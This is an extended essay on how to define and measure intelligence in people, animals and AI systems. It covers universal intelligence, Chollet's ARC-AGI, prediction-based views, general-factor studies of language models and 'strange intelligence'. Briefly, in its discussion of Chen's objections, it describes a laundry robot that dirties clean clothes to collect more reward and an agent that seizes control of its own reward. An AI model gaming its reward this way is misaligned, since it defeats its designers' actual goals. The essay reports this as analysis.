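Deep Blue plays chess brilliantly but scores very low because it earns almost no reward in other environments. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learning program, which keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten, it repeats whatever has worked best, and otherwise it acts at random. Deep Blue's low score agrees with Coelho Mollo's verdict, though few people would call the basic program intelligent either.

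The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described earlier and that no computer can run. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

Legg and Hutter don't know how well a human would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses, which is little help in an arbitrary environment, and they wonder whether people would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms. Their definition may therefore fail Carnap's requirement of similarity, that a new concept fit most of the old cases. People are the clearest examples of intelligence we have, so a definition that ranked them near a simple learning program would need other large advantages to justify adopting it.

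The agent's inner workings do not affect its score. In response to Block's argument, Legg and Hutter say they "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic look-up table. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, later proved that, under a version of the measure that gives distant rewards less weight, a table of AIXI's first k actions can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if k is large enough. Such a table would soon meet the same physical limits as Block's.

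Chen objects that defining intelligence as the pursuit of reward overvalues greedy agents. In one experiment, children could have one marshmallow now or more later, and we tend to think that waiting is the more intelligent choice. The objection is fair for a measure that counts only the next reward, but Legg and Hutter add up all rewards. They describe a playground slide where an agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Over the first two rounds, resting earns about 0.05 and climbing then sliding earns 0.25, so an agent that cannot wait scores worse.

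Another of Chen's objections is harder to answer. A laundry robot that is rewarded for cleaning clothes might dirty clean ones to wash them again, which earns a lot of reward but doesn't look intelligent. Legg and Hutter concede that an agent with complete control over its own rewards could give itself the maximum reward forever, which they compare to taking drugs. They suggest a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that monitors the environment and assigns rewards. Someone would still have to specify the goals well, and the formula measures only how well an agent pursues the rewards it gets.

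### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, just as a recipe is shorter in a language that has a word for béchamel sauce. Suppose a different reference machine needs 3 bits to describe the first environment in the example and 1 bit for the third. A's score falls to 0.125 and B's rises to 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.75, so B is now six times as intelligent as A by this formula, although neither agent has changed.

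A theorem limits this effect. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so changing the reference machine changes every K by at most a constant number of bits. But K is in the exponent, so a difference of c bits can multiply or divide an environment's weight by 2^c. Two bits were enough to reverse the ranking of A and B, and twenty could change a weight by a factor of about a million.

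Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could reverse the ranking of two agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter showed how large the effect can be, using an environment whose rewards depend only on an agent's first action. If the agent takes the action AIXI would take, it gets no reward from then on. If it takes any other action, it gets full reward for ever. A reference machine can be chosen that gives this environment 99 per cent of the total weight and leaves all the others with 1 per cent of their old weights. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

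By a similar method, Leike and Hutter proved that any policy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They concluded that the measure, which Hutter had helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter call such reference machines unnatural, but nobody has found a good rule for excluding them. We could require a short translation program between the reference machine and some standard one, but then we would have to choose the standard. The rule also might not exclude much, because adding only about seven bits to each program is enough to reduce the ordinary environments to 1 per cent of their old weights. Markus Müller looked for a mathematical way to single out the most natural machines, but failed.

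The formula is therefore exact only after someone has picked a reference machine, and people who pick different ones can disagree about which of two agents is more intelligent. This is a serious failure for a definition whose main attraction is its exactness.

### Why nobody can calculate the score

Even with an agreed reference machine, no method can calculate K for every environment. To be sure we had found the shortest program, we would need to know what every shorter program does, but no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish.

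Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is not a test, and compare intelligence with randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a certain set of tests, someone could construct a sequence that followed a pattern and still passed them all. It is better to define randomness as the absence of any pattern and accept that our tests for it are imperfect. This argument is more persuasive now that companies can train AI systems for particular benchmarks. But to guide research, a definition still needs a test that approximates it.

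Legg and Hutter suggest generating programs at random, treating each one as an environment, and weighting an agent's results by the length of the program. They would also replace K with a computable measure that counts running time as well as length. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) proposes a practical way to approximate the measure.

An older test, Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, uses a computable measure of complexity. It asks people or programs to continue sequences of letters. The sequence a, d, g, j, which continues with m, has a complexity of 9. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which alternates between two patterns and continues with g, has a complexity of 12. People's results on the test looked reasonable. However, the test requires spotting patterns but not acting, so it leaves out much of what Legg and Hutter wanted to measure.

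### Dividing by resources

If someone gave you ten billion dollars, you could achieve many more goals than before, but you wouldn't be more intelligent. *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”* uses this example to argue for dividing optimisation power, a system's ability to achieve its goals across many environments, by the resources it uses:

intelligence = optimisation power ÷ resources used

Suppose one program has an optimisation power of 100 and uses 50 units of computing, while another has a power of 10 and uses 2 units. Dividing power by computing gives scores of 2 and 5, so the program that achieves much less counts as more intelligent.

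Legg and Hutter reject this kind of definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. And if someone discovered a vastly more powerful way of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they used so much computing power. They think efficiency is well worth pursuing, but as a separate aim.

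The two examples conflict less than they seem to. In Legg and Hutter's model, money belongs to the environment, and every agent faces the same environments. A gift of ten billion dollars would therefore not raise anyone's score, so the formula handles money correctly without dividing by anything. But a brain is part of the agent, and we don't usually rate people as less intelligent for having larger brains. Computing power is harder to classify. It resembles money in that a company can buy more of it for the same program, but the program could do nothing without it.

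Dividing by resources favours systems that use few of them, such as small learning programs, over large language models that achieve far more. The ranking can also change with the unit used to measure resources, much as it does with the reference machine, because one system may use less electricity while another takes less time or costs less to build. The variant is therefore no more exact than the original, and in cases like the rat it is further from what people mean by intelligence.

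### Skills learned

Universal intelligence does reward one kind of efficiency, because an agent that learns from fewer mistakes collects more reward. The AI researcher François Chollet puts this at the centre of his definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", given three things:

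- priors: what the system knows, or has built into it, before it starts;
- experience: what it goes through while learning the task;
- generalisation difficulty: how far the task goes beyond what the system's priors and experience have prepared it for.

*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) puts the idea more simply, as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the learning required. If we leave out the weights and averages in Chollet's full formula, a system that reaches a chosen level of skill at a task scores:

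generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Suppose two programs reach the same level at a new game, with a difficulty of 12 for both. Both start with priors of 2, but the first needs 4 units of experience and the second needs 10. Dividing difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives scores of 12 ÷ (2 + 4) = 2 and 12 ÷ (2 + 10) = 1. By this formula, the first program is twice as intelligent as the second, even though no one could tell them apart by watching them play.

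Chollet calls skill "merely the output of the process of intelligence". Developers can give a system any amount of skill at a task through enough built-in knowledge or training, so skill alone is weak evidence of how the system would handle something new. By this standard, the two chess masters in the *Nature* commentary are equally skilled, but the faster learner is more intelligent.

The psychologists Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai make a similar distinction in *Defining intelligence* (2024). They define intelligence, in people and artificial systems, as the maximal capacity to achieve novel goals. They argue that when developers train a system on material that resembles the test, a high score shows artificial achievement or expertise, not artificial intelligence. Likewise, a student who has memorised ten years of past exam papers may get top marks without being especially bright.

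Both proposals narrow the concept by excluding mere skill, but they can lead to different judgments of the same system. A program that solves an entirely new kind of problem after an enormous amount of training on other things meets Gignac and Szodorai's requirement of achieving a novel goal. It may still score badly on Chollet's formula because it needed so much experience.

Chollet insists on controlling for priors and experience because unlimited amounts of them can produce skill without intelligence, which conflicts with Chen's description of his definition as assuming unlimited data and computing power. Chen's other objections are better. Children learn some things faster than adults do, so the definition may imply that people become less intelligent as they grow up. And if one student learns quickly at first and then slows down, while another starts slowly and later overtakes the first,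 we can't say which learns more efficiently until we have chosen a level of skill for them to reach.

The objection about children is partly a matter of emphasis. Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems, from crystallised intelligence, a person's accumulated knowledge and abilities. Chollet's formula measures something close to fluid intelligence, but by "intelligence" we often mean more than that. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the proposal, doubts that our broad everyday notion reduces to efficient learning, but grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of it.

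### What the ARC-AGI results show

Chollet designed a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to go with the definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the person or program has to work out the rule that connects the grids in each pair and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle from the second version, ARC-AGI-2, the rule is to count the dots inside each of several frames and copy the frame with the most dots, in the colour of the dots. Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025) explain in *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction* that such puzzles are meant to be easy for people and hard for machines.

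The third version, ARC-AGI-3, uses unfamiliar interactive environments. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the benchmark was released in March 2026, people could solve all of the environments, while the best AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to the company's models, according to results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

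By Chollet's definition, this is much better evidence of intelligence than a high exam mark, because the agent has to learn how each environment works during the test. Chollet published the definition years before any system could do this, so anyone who used it to deny that earlier language models were intelligent should count the new results in favour of GPT-6.2 Astra.

But the score still measures skill. To find out how efficiently the model learned, we would have to divide by the prior knowledge and experience it brought to the test. Between March and November, OpenAI may have made its models better at learning, given them more practice at similar puzzles, or both. Better learning would raise a model's intelligence by Chollet's definition, while practice would mainly increase the denominator. We can't tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

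It is just as hard to say what people bring to the test. A ten-year-old has years of practice with objects, goals and games, and a brain that evolved over millions of years. If we count the text a language model was trained on, we need a good reason to leave out evolution. Chollet tries to make the comparison fair by judging general AI against human intelligence, using tasks that rely on similar basic knowledge. This makes the definition openly anthropocentric, so it fails Coelho Mollo's condition of species-neutrality.

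The testing software can matter too. If the adapted setup that raised the score from 70.3% to 100% includes advice on how to explore, that advice is a prior supplied by engineers, and the formula should account for it.

Any test of this kind will also stop working eventually, because its puzzles are no longer new once developers know what they are like. The first ARC test stopped distinguishing people from machines when OpenAI's more resource-intensive systems did well on it, and GPT-6.2 Astra has now scored 95.8% on the second. Researchers who accept Chollet's definition will have to keep writing new tests.

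Chollet's definition excludes Deep Blue and Block's look-up machine, which learn nothing, and covers any program that learns varied tasks from a few examples. Whether it ranks today's language models above or below people depends on how we count their training. Nobody has a practical way to make this comparison, because companies rarely disclose all their training data and researchers have no agreed method for adding up a person's priors. The definition therefore fails on fruitfulness, at least for comparing people with machines, though it does better for comparing programs whose training researchers control.

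### Predictions made

To learn a skill from a few examples, a system has to predict what will work in new cases. Some researchers therefore regard prediction as more basic than learning or success. They can also measure the difference between what a system predicted and what happened.

Poth and colleagues divide the accuracy of predictions into trueness and precision. Predictions are true if their average is close to the right value, and precise if they are close to one another. Suppose the temperature is 20 degrees on three days. Forecasts of 15, 20 and 25 are true but imprecise, while three forecasts of 17 are precise but not true. An animal needs both. For example, a hawk will starve if its dives are right on average but each misses by a metre.

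If intelligence were only a matter of avoiding prediction errors, the best strategy might be to stay in a dark, silent room where nothing surprising happens. Chen raises this objection, known as the dark room problem, against theories on which the brain's basic aim is to minimise surprise. Poth and colleagues could answer it, because they link prediction to the control of the body. On their view, a healthy body temperature is a kind of prediction, and an animal that gets too cold reduces the error by shivering or moving somewhere warmer. An animal that stayed in the dark room would soon be hungry, which is a large error of the same kind.

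Poth and colleagues therefore understand intelligent behaviour as adaptive control, which means using accurate predictions to act successfully in a changing environment without wasting energy. A rat in a Y-shaped maze first explores both arms. Once it knows the maze, it pauses at the fork, and cells in its brain become active as if it were running down one of the arms. Trying out a route in this way uses less energy than running it.

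An intelligent animal must also apply its predictions in new contexts and fill in the details each one requires. Poth and colleagues call this re-concretisation. Northwestern crows, for example, hide food beside rocks, in clumps of grass and in river banks, and must adapt the same technique to each place.

Poth and colleagues argue that language models do this badly because they learn from a fixed set of data, lose detail when they generalise, and produce an output for each input and then do nothing. A ballet dancer who takes up salsa can draw on a trained sense of balance and timing, whereas a language model can only describe the steps. Poth and colleagues also mention an image-recognition network that had learned to detect blurred backgrounds, which are common in photographs of animals. It therefore seemed to detect animals, but it failed on pictures without such backgrounds.

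Some of this has dated quickly. In 2025 Poth and colleagues thought that a model would need representative examples to do reliably well on ARC-AGI-2, and said AI systems could not transfer their skills to new contexts. But an agent that works out unfamiliar environments by acting in them, as GPT-6.2 Astra does in ARC-AGI-3, applies what it knows to new situations and corrects itself through feedback. The point about the dancer still holds for any system without a body, but it shows that the system lacks a particular skill, which a person who has never danced also lacks.

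A more lasting difference is that an animal's mistakes use up its energy and may kill it, while a program faces no such consequences. This is a good reason to study animals and programs separately, and Poth and colleagues offer their account mainly as one of biological intelligence. They also suggest how to extend the idea of being well adapted to artificial systems, by asking whether a system is likely to persist and to copy itself or spread information. By that standard, a computer virus that infects millions of machines is very well adapted, while a theorem-prover that someone uses once and deletes is not. The view covers crows and rats and explains a good deal about them, but it fails on similarity as a shared concept for animals and machines.

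### Benefiting from predictions

Chen's Extended Predictive Hypothesis defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". Chen adds the requirement to benefit because a weather-forecasting system predicts very well, but hardly anyone would call it intelligent. A purely predictive definition would also have to rank two people equally if both foresee rain but only one takes an umbrella.

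Chen calls the ability to benefit "gainability" and divides it into thinking of possible actions and judging how good their results would be. Suppose two people correctly predict a large olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls, while the other reserves the olive presses early and makes a fortune by renting them out. The second person thought of a better way to use the same prediction.

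Chen also distinguishes reactive from spontaneous prediction. Reactive prediction is a fast response to something happening now, such as jumping out of the way of a truck. Spontaneous prediction needs no outside trigger and includes planning and forming hypotheses. According to Chen, current AI agents are good at reactive prediction but lack spontaneous prediction or gainability, so they aren't intelligent.

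The claim about spontaneous prediction is hard to maintain for recent agents. They begin with a user's request, but people's plans often begin with a request too. The agents then form plans, test guesses about an unfamiliar environment and revise them, which is most of what Chen means by spontaneous prediction.

The claim about gainability depends on who has to benefit. Chen connects gainability with a sense of self and improving one's own state, which today's agents may well lack. If that is the condition, it is close to Bruiger's requirement that things matter to the system, and it excludes machines however well they predict and act. But Chen also says an action can be intelligent when it benefits someone else the agent values, such as a family member.

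Chen's own proposed test uses this looser idea. A robot does the laundry in a simulated house where the experimenters control the weather. To test its predictions, they ask it when to hang the clothes out and bring them in. They then measure its gainability by how wet the clothes are at the end. Because dry clothes benefit the household rather than the robot, an ordinary machine with no interests of its own could pass this test, although Chen says that current agents do not qualify.

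Chen hasn't settled what "benefit" means, so two people can apply the definition to the same agent and reach opposite verdicts. The definition therefore fails on exactness. It also lacks a rule for combining its two parts into one score. If one investor predicts prices correctly 90 per cent of the time but makes little money, and another is right 60 per cent of the time and makes a great deal, we can't use the definition to decide which is more intelligent.

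## Whether there is one capacity for the concept to name

Legg and Hutter's formula and Chollet's both produce a single number, which is informative only if the abilities it summarizes are related. Zoologists stopped counting whales as fish because animals that live in water have little else in common, and a concept of intelligence that covers people, octopuses and language models might also group things with little in common. If their successes come from unrelated abilities, knowing that something is intelligent does little to help us predict what else it can do.

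### Intelligence realism and pluralism

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) argues that AI researchers tend to assume, without saying so, that intelligence is either one capacity or many. Intelligence realists hold that a single computational process constitutes intelligence in all systems, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is an example of this view. Intelligence pluralists hold that intelligence consists of many processes with no common measure, that we can understand each one only in its own surroundings, and that ranking different kinds of system by intelligence is impossible or meaningless.

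Language models improve at many tasks as developers make them larger. Realists take this as progress towards one general ability. Pluralists reply that the huge collection of text used to train the models contains patterns useful for many tasks, and that developers have become good at optimising for their own tests.

Oldenburg and colleagues illustrate pluralism with desert ants. An ant tracks how far and in which direction it has walked, and uses this to work out the way back to its nest. The method works on featureless ground but would fail in a forest, where obstacles block the way and landmarks are a better guide. If each method is best in its own setting, the pluralist says, there is no best method overall. The realist answers that both methods solve one problem, finding a path under uncertainty. The pluralist replies that this problem exists only for the human observer, since ants merely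 follow chemical gradients that happened to help them survive.

That rejoinder doesn't fit the example, because these ants navigate by distance and direction. Human observers didn't invent the problem either, since an ant that can't find its nest is likely to die. The example does show that no single method of navigation works best everywhere, but a realist can accept this. A hiker who counts paces in the desert and looks for landmarks in the forest can match the method to the terrain, which the ant can't do. That ability is much closer to what people mean by intelligence than either method is.

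Oldenburg and colleagues admit that pluralism also has a drawback. If every strategy that works in its own setting counts as intelligent, then so does every surviving species, and the word "loses discriminatory power". They suggest that other properties would then be more useful, such as a system's efficiency, its inventiveness and the danger it poses to others. A concept that broad fails Coelho Mollo's condition of distinctiveness.

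But pluralists can avoid this problem by giving up part of their view. Sprinting and marathon running are different capacities, and few people excel at both, yet we can easily compare two sprinters. It is harder to say who is the better athlete overall. A decathlon has an official points table, but a different table could produce a different winner. So there can be many capacities even if each has its own measure and its own demanding standard. Oldenburg and colleagues allow for such intermediate positions, although their definition of pluralism excludes these positions.

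### The general factor in people

Psychologists have argued about whether intelligence is one capacity or many since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single underlying variable, *g* or general intelligence, explains this pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews the evidence, then applies the same methods to machines.

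The basic method is to look for one quantity that accounts for as much as possible of the differences in people's scores. In its simplest form, called principal component analysis, this quantity is a weighted sum of the scores. If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, and there are K tests, the first component accounts for this share of the variance:

(1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

If twelve tests are uncorrelated, the first principal component explains 1/12 of the variance in scores, or about 8%. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.4, it explains 5.4/12, or 45%. In people, it typically explains between 40% and 60%.

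Psychologists have good reasons to take this result seriously. When researchers build different sets of tests, the versions of *g* they extract correlate at more than 0.95. *g* also predicts health and success at school and work. John Carroll's survey of such studies placed *g* at the top of a hierarchy, with broad abilities such as accumulated knowledge and reasoning about new problems below it, and narrow skills at the bottom.

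None of this shows that *g* is a single thing in the brain. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, a statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a capacity that would cause it. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that the pattern could arise without the capacity. Suppose the mind contains 100 small, unrelated abilities and each test draws equally on 50 of them, picked at random. Two tests will share about 25 abilities, so people's scores on them will correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5, even though there is no general ability. The pattern could also arise if abilities help one another grow. For example, children who read more learn more words, which makes reading easier.

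The philosopher Davide Serpico has argued that we need not treat intelligence as a kind, meaning a group whose members share some underlying nature, as samples of gold do. Physical fitness is a useful concept without being a kind in this sense. Strength, stamina and speed of recovery tend to go together, partly because the same habits improve all of them, but no organ of fitness explains why they do. A coach can still learn a lot from hearing that someone is fit. If human intelligence is like this, the concept can still support predictions, but we can't assume that the same abilities will go together in a system with a different construction and history.

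### The general factor in language models

Researchers can look for a general factor in machines by treating language models as test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac did this with 591 models and found that every test correlated positively with every other. They interpreted the common factor as general achievement rather than general intelligence, because it resembled accumulated knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems.

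Later studies found the same pattern in other collections. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed the results of thousands of openly available models on 19 sets of puzzles, ranging from logic to sarcasm. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used ten standard benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used scores taken from a public leaderboard on 6 July 2026, including scores on four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools.

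| Study | Systems | Tests | Share due to the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variance the tests share |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

The studies used different methods, so the percentages are not exactly comparable, but all are higher than the usual figure for people. Language models that do well on one benchmark are very likely to do well on the others. Zhu thought the benchmarks for paid work might form a separate group, but they did not.

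The samples are effectively smaller than they look because the systems in them are not independent. Zhu's 96 entries include the same model at different settings for how much it reasons before answering, and the leaderboard Kearns used had 4,576 models but only 64 architectures.

### Why the models' scores rise together

If we tested every mobile phone sold in the past fifteen years on its camera, battery, screen and speed, newer phones would do better on everything, and so would more expensive ones. A single factor would then explain most of the differences, even though no one capacity of a phone both takes the pictures and stores the charge. Release date and size could likewise produce a single factor in language models' test scores, even if no single capacity underlies them.

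Krakauer corrected for release date by comparing each model's performance with what was expected for its date, which lowered the first component's share from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the differences in the first factor, and correcting for it lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to about 60%. Much of the general factor therefore remains even among models of the same age.

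When Kearns removed the effect of the systems' size, measured by the number of parameters, the average correlation between sets of puzzles fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns concluded that the dominant factor was largely a stand-in for size, and proposed a statistical model that treats size as a cause of several capabilities. In this model, the three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, so none dominates.

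However, Kearns also tried a version that left size out, and its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, so including size can't explain why the dominant factor broke up. The versions with and without size both assumed that scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve, while the version with a dominant factor assumed a straight line. Whether one factor dominates these data therefore depends heavily on the assumed relationship between scores and ability.

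Developers make models more capable partly by making them larger and improving their methods over time, so it would also be a mistake to treat size and release date as mere distortions. If people with bigger brains did better on every test, we wouldn't conclude that their ability was an illusion caused by brain size. Zhu makes a similar point about release date, which reflects real progress as well as the passing of time. We can't tell from the scores alone whether size improves one capacity or many separate ones. To find out, researchers would have to change one ability, for example by training a model only on geometry, and see which others changed with it.

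Shared training data is a harder problem. Krakauer notes that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and developers know the benchmarks and try to score well on them. Two tests may correlate because the same companies prepared well for both. Nobody can easily correct for this while companies keep their training data secret.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has begun to decline as developers specialise. On the five benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among those released over the next six months. Each figure comes from only seven models. In Zhu's much later sample, which covers a wider range of tests, the first component explained 79%, which is not evidence that the factor is disappearing.

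A second argument for specialisation is weaker still. After removing the general component from the scores, Krakauer found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24, and inferred that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But the calculation produces negative correlations by itself. If we subtract each pupil's average mark from their marks in five subjects, the results must add up to zero, so a pupil who is above their own average in one subject must be below it in another. With five equally weighted tests, this gives an average correlation of about −0.25 whether or not there is any trade-off. When Krakauer removed only the effect of date, all the correlations stayed positive.

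There is better evidence that a single number leaves something out. Zhu hid each benchmark in turn and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. Three factors gave somewhat better predictions than one, but one factor did better under another family of statistical methods. The number of factors also depends partly on the analyst's choices. Zhu reports that one earlier study found three factors in 29 models and another found eight in 60.

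Finer measurements show more variety. *BenchScope* (2026) reports that the first component accounts for 50.5% of the variance among the tasks in one programming benchmark but 16.5% in another, BigCodeBench. Some of the remaining variance is noise that a total score would average out. But in BigCodeBench the second component separates models specialised for code from general-purpose ones, and it reappears when researchers use different subsets of models, while later components do not.

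### Scoring machines on a human model

If machines and people both have a general factor, it may seem reasonable to measure them on the same scheme. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence as an AI system that has at least as wide a range of mental abilities as a well-educated adult and is at least as good at them. Krakauer explains that the paper bases its measure on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the hierarchy of human abilities that grew out of work like Carroll's.

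Reporting each broad ability separately is more informative than giving a single exam score, because a high score in one ability can't hide the lack of another. But the categories come from the way abilities vary among people, and abilities may group differently in machines. In Krakauer's data, once the general component is removed, school arithmetic groups with writing code, while competition mathematics groups with graduate-level science. A scheme built for people would probably put both kinds of mathematics together. This grouping is uncertain because the data cover only 19 models, but a scheme for both people and machines would need this sort of evidence.

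The definition has not become an agreed standard. The *Nature* commentary of February 2026 used a looser one, and two months later Krakauer proposed putting less emphasis on general intelligence and studying the dimensions along which systems vary. The human standard is a sensible choice for a company that wants to know whether a system could replace an educated adult, but a poor one for any machine that is useful because it does what people can't.

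### Strange intelligence

A machine could match a person's total score with a very different set of strengths. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think we should expect this. They call typical human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", meaning that AI combines superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others, and sometimes combines insight with errors that hardly any person would make. Strangeness depends on how much an intelligence differs from ours, so it comes in degrees. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than that of an octopus, which is in turn more familiar than a language model's, since an octopus, like us, has to find food and mates.

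Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. Their definition is close to Legg and Hutter's but doesn't produce a single score. They argue that there are enormous numbers of possible goals and environments, and that no list or weighting of them is uniquely correct. One reasonable scheme might give a system a score of 3.56, and an equally reasonable one might give it a very different score.

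Chilson and Schwitzgebel are wary of judging a machine's general intelligence by its strange mistakes. An image classifier may label thousands of photographs correctly and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle after a change too small for people to see. Critics have treated such errors as proof that the system never understood its categories. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, which would look just as ridiculous to a creature immune to them, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. They are just as wary of inferring wide ability from a machine's high IQ score.

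Haznitrama and colleagues provide a good test of the idea. They gave ten language models three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the test-taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can't contain one. People find it hard to remember which boxes they have opened. The models had the complete record, but some scored close to zero on the hardest version with pictures because they couldn't use it properly. In one comparison, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a written description that contained no new information.

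A test of abstract patterns produced a similar contrast. People did much better with pictures than with strings of symbols, while models tended to do better with symbols. This is strangeness in Chilson and Schwitzgebel's sense, since a person who could solve the symbolic puzzles would rarely fail the pictorial ones.

The same study also suggests that models' unfamiliar profile of abilities may become more human. Haznitrama and colleagues compared which versions of the tests were hard for people and which were hard for models. For eight of the ten models, the pattern of difficulty had no positive relation to the human one. But the patterns for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models in the study, matched people's about as closely as people's matched one another's. The human sample was tiny, with at most eleven participants in the researchers' own tests, and developers have since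 released stronger models. Still, Chilson and Schwitzgebel's prediction that machines will keep an unfamiliar profile is empirical and could be wrong.

The AI that ran a shop at a loss is not a good example of a strange failure, because many clever people would also run a shop badly. Current systems are unusual in how uneven their performance is within what looks to us like one task. For example, how well they read a grid can depend on whether it is given in words or as a picture.

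Strange intelligence is compatible with the strong general factor in language models, because the factor describes how models differ from one another. All of them could be much better with text than with pictures and still rank in nearly the same order on both. A single score would then work well for comparing language models with each other but badly for comparing them with people.

### Can an agent be intelligent on its own?

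A system's abilities also vary with its surroundings. In *Extended Intelligence* (2022), the philosopher David Barack and the AI researcher Andrew Jaegle conclude from this that agents are never intelligent by themselves. On their view, intelligence is a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and it belongs to an agent together with its context.

Barack and Jaegle begin with a battery, a wire and a socket. Together these will light a bulb that someone screws in, but no single part or pair of parts will. The disposition to light bulbs therefore belongs to the whole. They then describe three men with Alzheimer's disease. Otto wanders around Manhattan and eventually reaches his museum, because the regular grid of streets limits how lost he can get. Notto has directions in a notebook and gets there sooner. Wotto has lost his phone in the woods and can't find his car.

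Otto and Wotto have much the same abilities, but only Otto can navigate. The argument is that something lacks a disposition if, just as it is, it never does what the disposition involves when the occasion arises. A man without streets, signs or notes never navigates, so the disposition to navigate must belong to the man and his surroundings together.

This argument moves too quickly from what an ability needs to what has the ability. Salt needs water to dissolve, but the water isn't part of what is soluble. Barack and Jaegle raise this problem themselves with the example of a plant, which needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen. They propose that something in the surroundings is part of the intelligent system only if it helps with a particular type of task. Oxygen doesn't count, because Otto needs it for everything he does, but the street grid could, because it helps him only to find his way.

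Under the proposal, a notebook that contains only street directions would be part of Notto's intelligence, but a phone that he used for directions, arithmetic, shopping and letters would not, because it helps with so many types of task. This is odd, since the phone does more for him than the notebook. Barack and Jaegle accept that their conditions won't settle every case, but this case is fairly central, because people and AI agents rely most on general-purpose tools.

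They conclude from their thesis that intelligence depends on context, is always intelligence at particular tasks, and has no common measure across agents. They add that a strictly general artificial intelligence is impossible, because no one can be good at tasks in general. But they allow comparisons once we fix the context and choose a measure of success, which makes the third conclusion much milder than it sounds. For example, Notto with his notebook navigates better than Otto without one, and we can say by how much. A person and a program that attempt the same tasks with the same tools can be compared in the same way.

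Another of Barack and Jaegle's examples counts against their thesis. Fred is a Stone Age craftsman who spent years learning to make the best axes of his time. George, in the year 3000, presses a handful of buttons for a living, and the automated system he controls makes far better tools. Barack and Jaegle use the example to show how hard it is to compare agents from different worlds. But many readers will think that Fred is more intelligent, and they can think so only if they separate what each man contributes from what his surroundings contribute.

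The thesis is still good advice for reporting AI results. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models than with the standard one, so each score reflects both the model and the setup. Krakauer compares testing a model without its usual tools to testing literate people while forbidding them to write. If we report which tools a model had, we don't have to decide whether they are part of the intelligent system.

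### One concept with qualifications

There is little evidence for realism in its full form. The general factor in people and the one in language models are separate patterns, and neither shows that one process produces both. To support that claim, researchers would need to find that abilities correlate in the same way in both groups, or that both groups share a mechanism.

The evidence does not support giving up all comparison either. Suppose a new model beats an old one on all twelve of Zhu's benchmarks. Any weighting that gives every benchmark some weight will rank the new model higher. The objection that weights are arbitrary therefore matters only when each system wins some of the tests, as often happens when we compare a machine with a person.

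This favours keeping one concept of intelligence without expecting it to provide a single scale. Coelho Mollo's four features could apply to a crow, a child and a language-model agent, and in each case we could expect varied and flexible success, even if the three had nothing else in common. The concept would then work like fitness. We can meaningfully call both a swimmer and a weightlifter fit without being able to say which is fitter.

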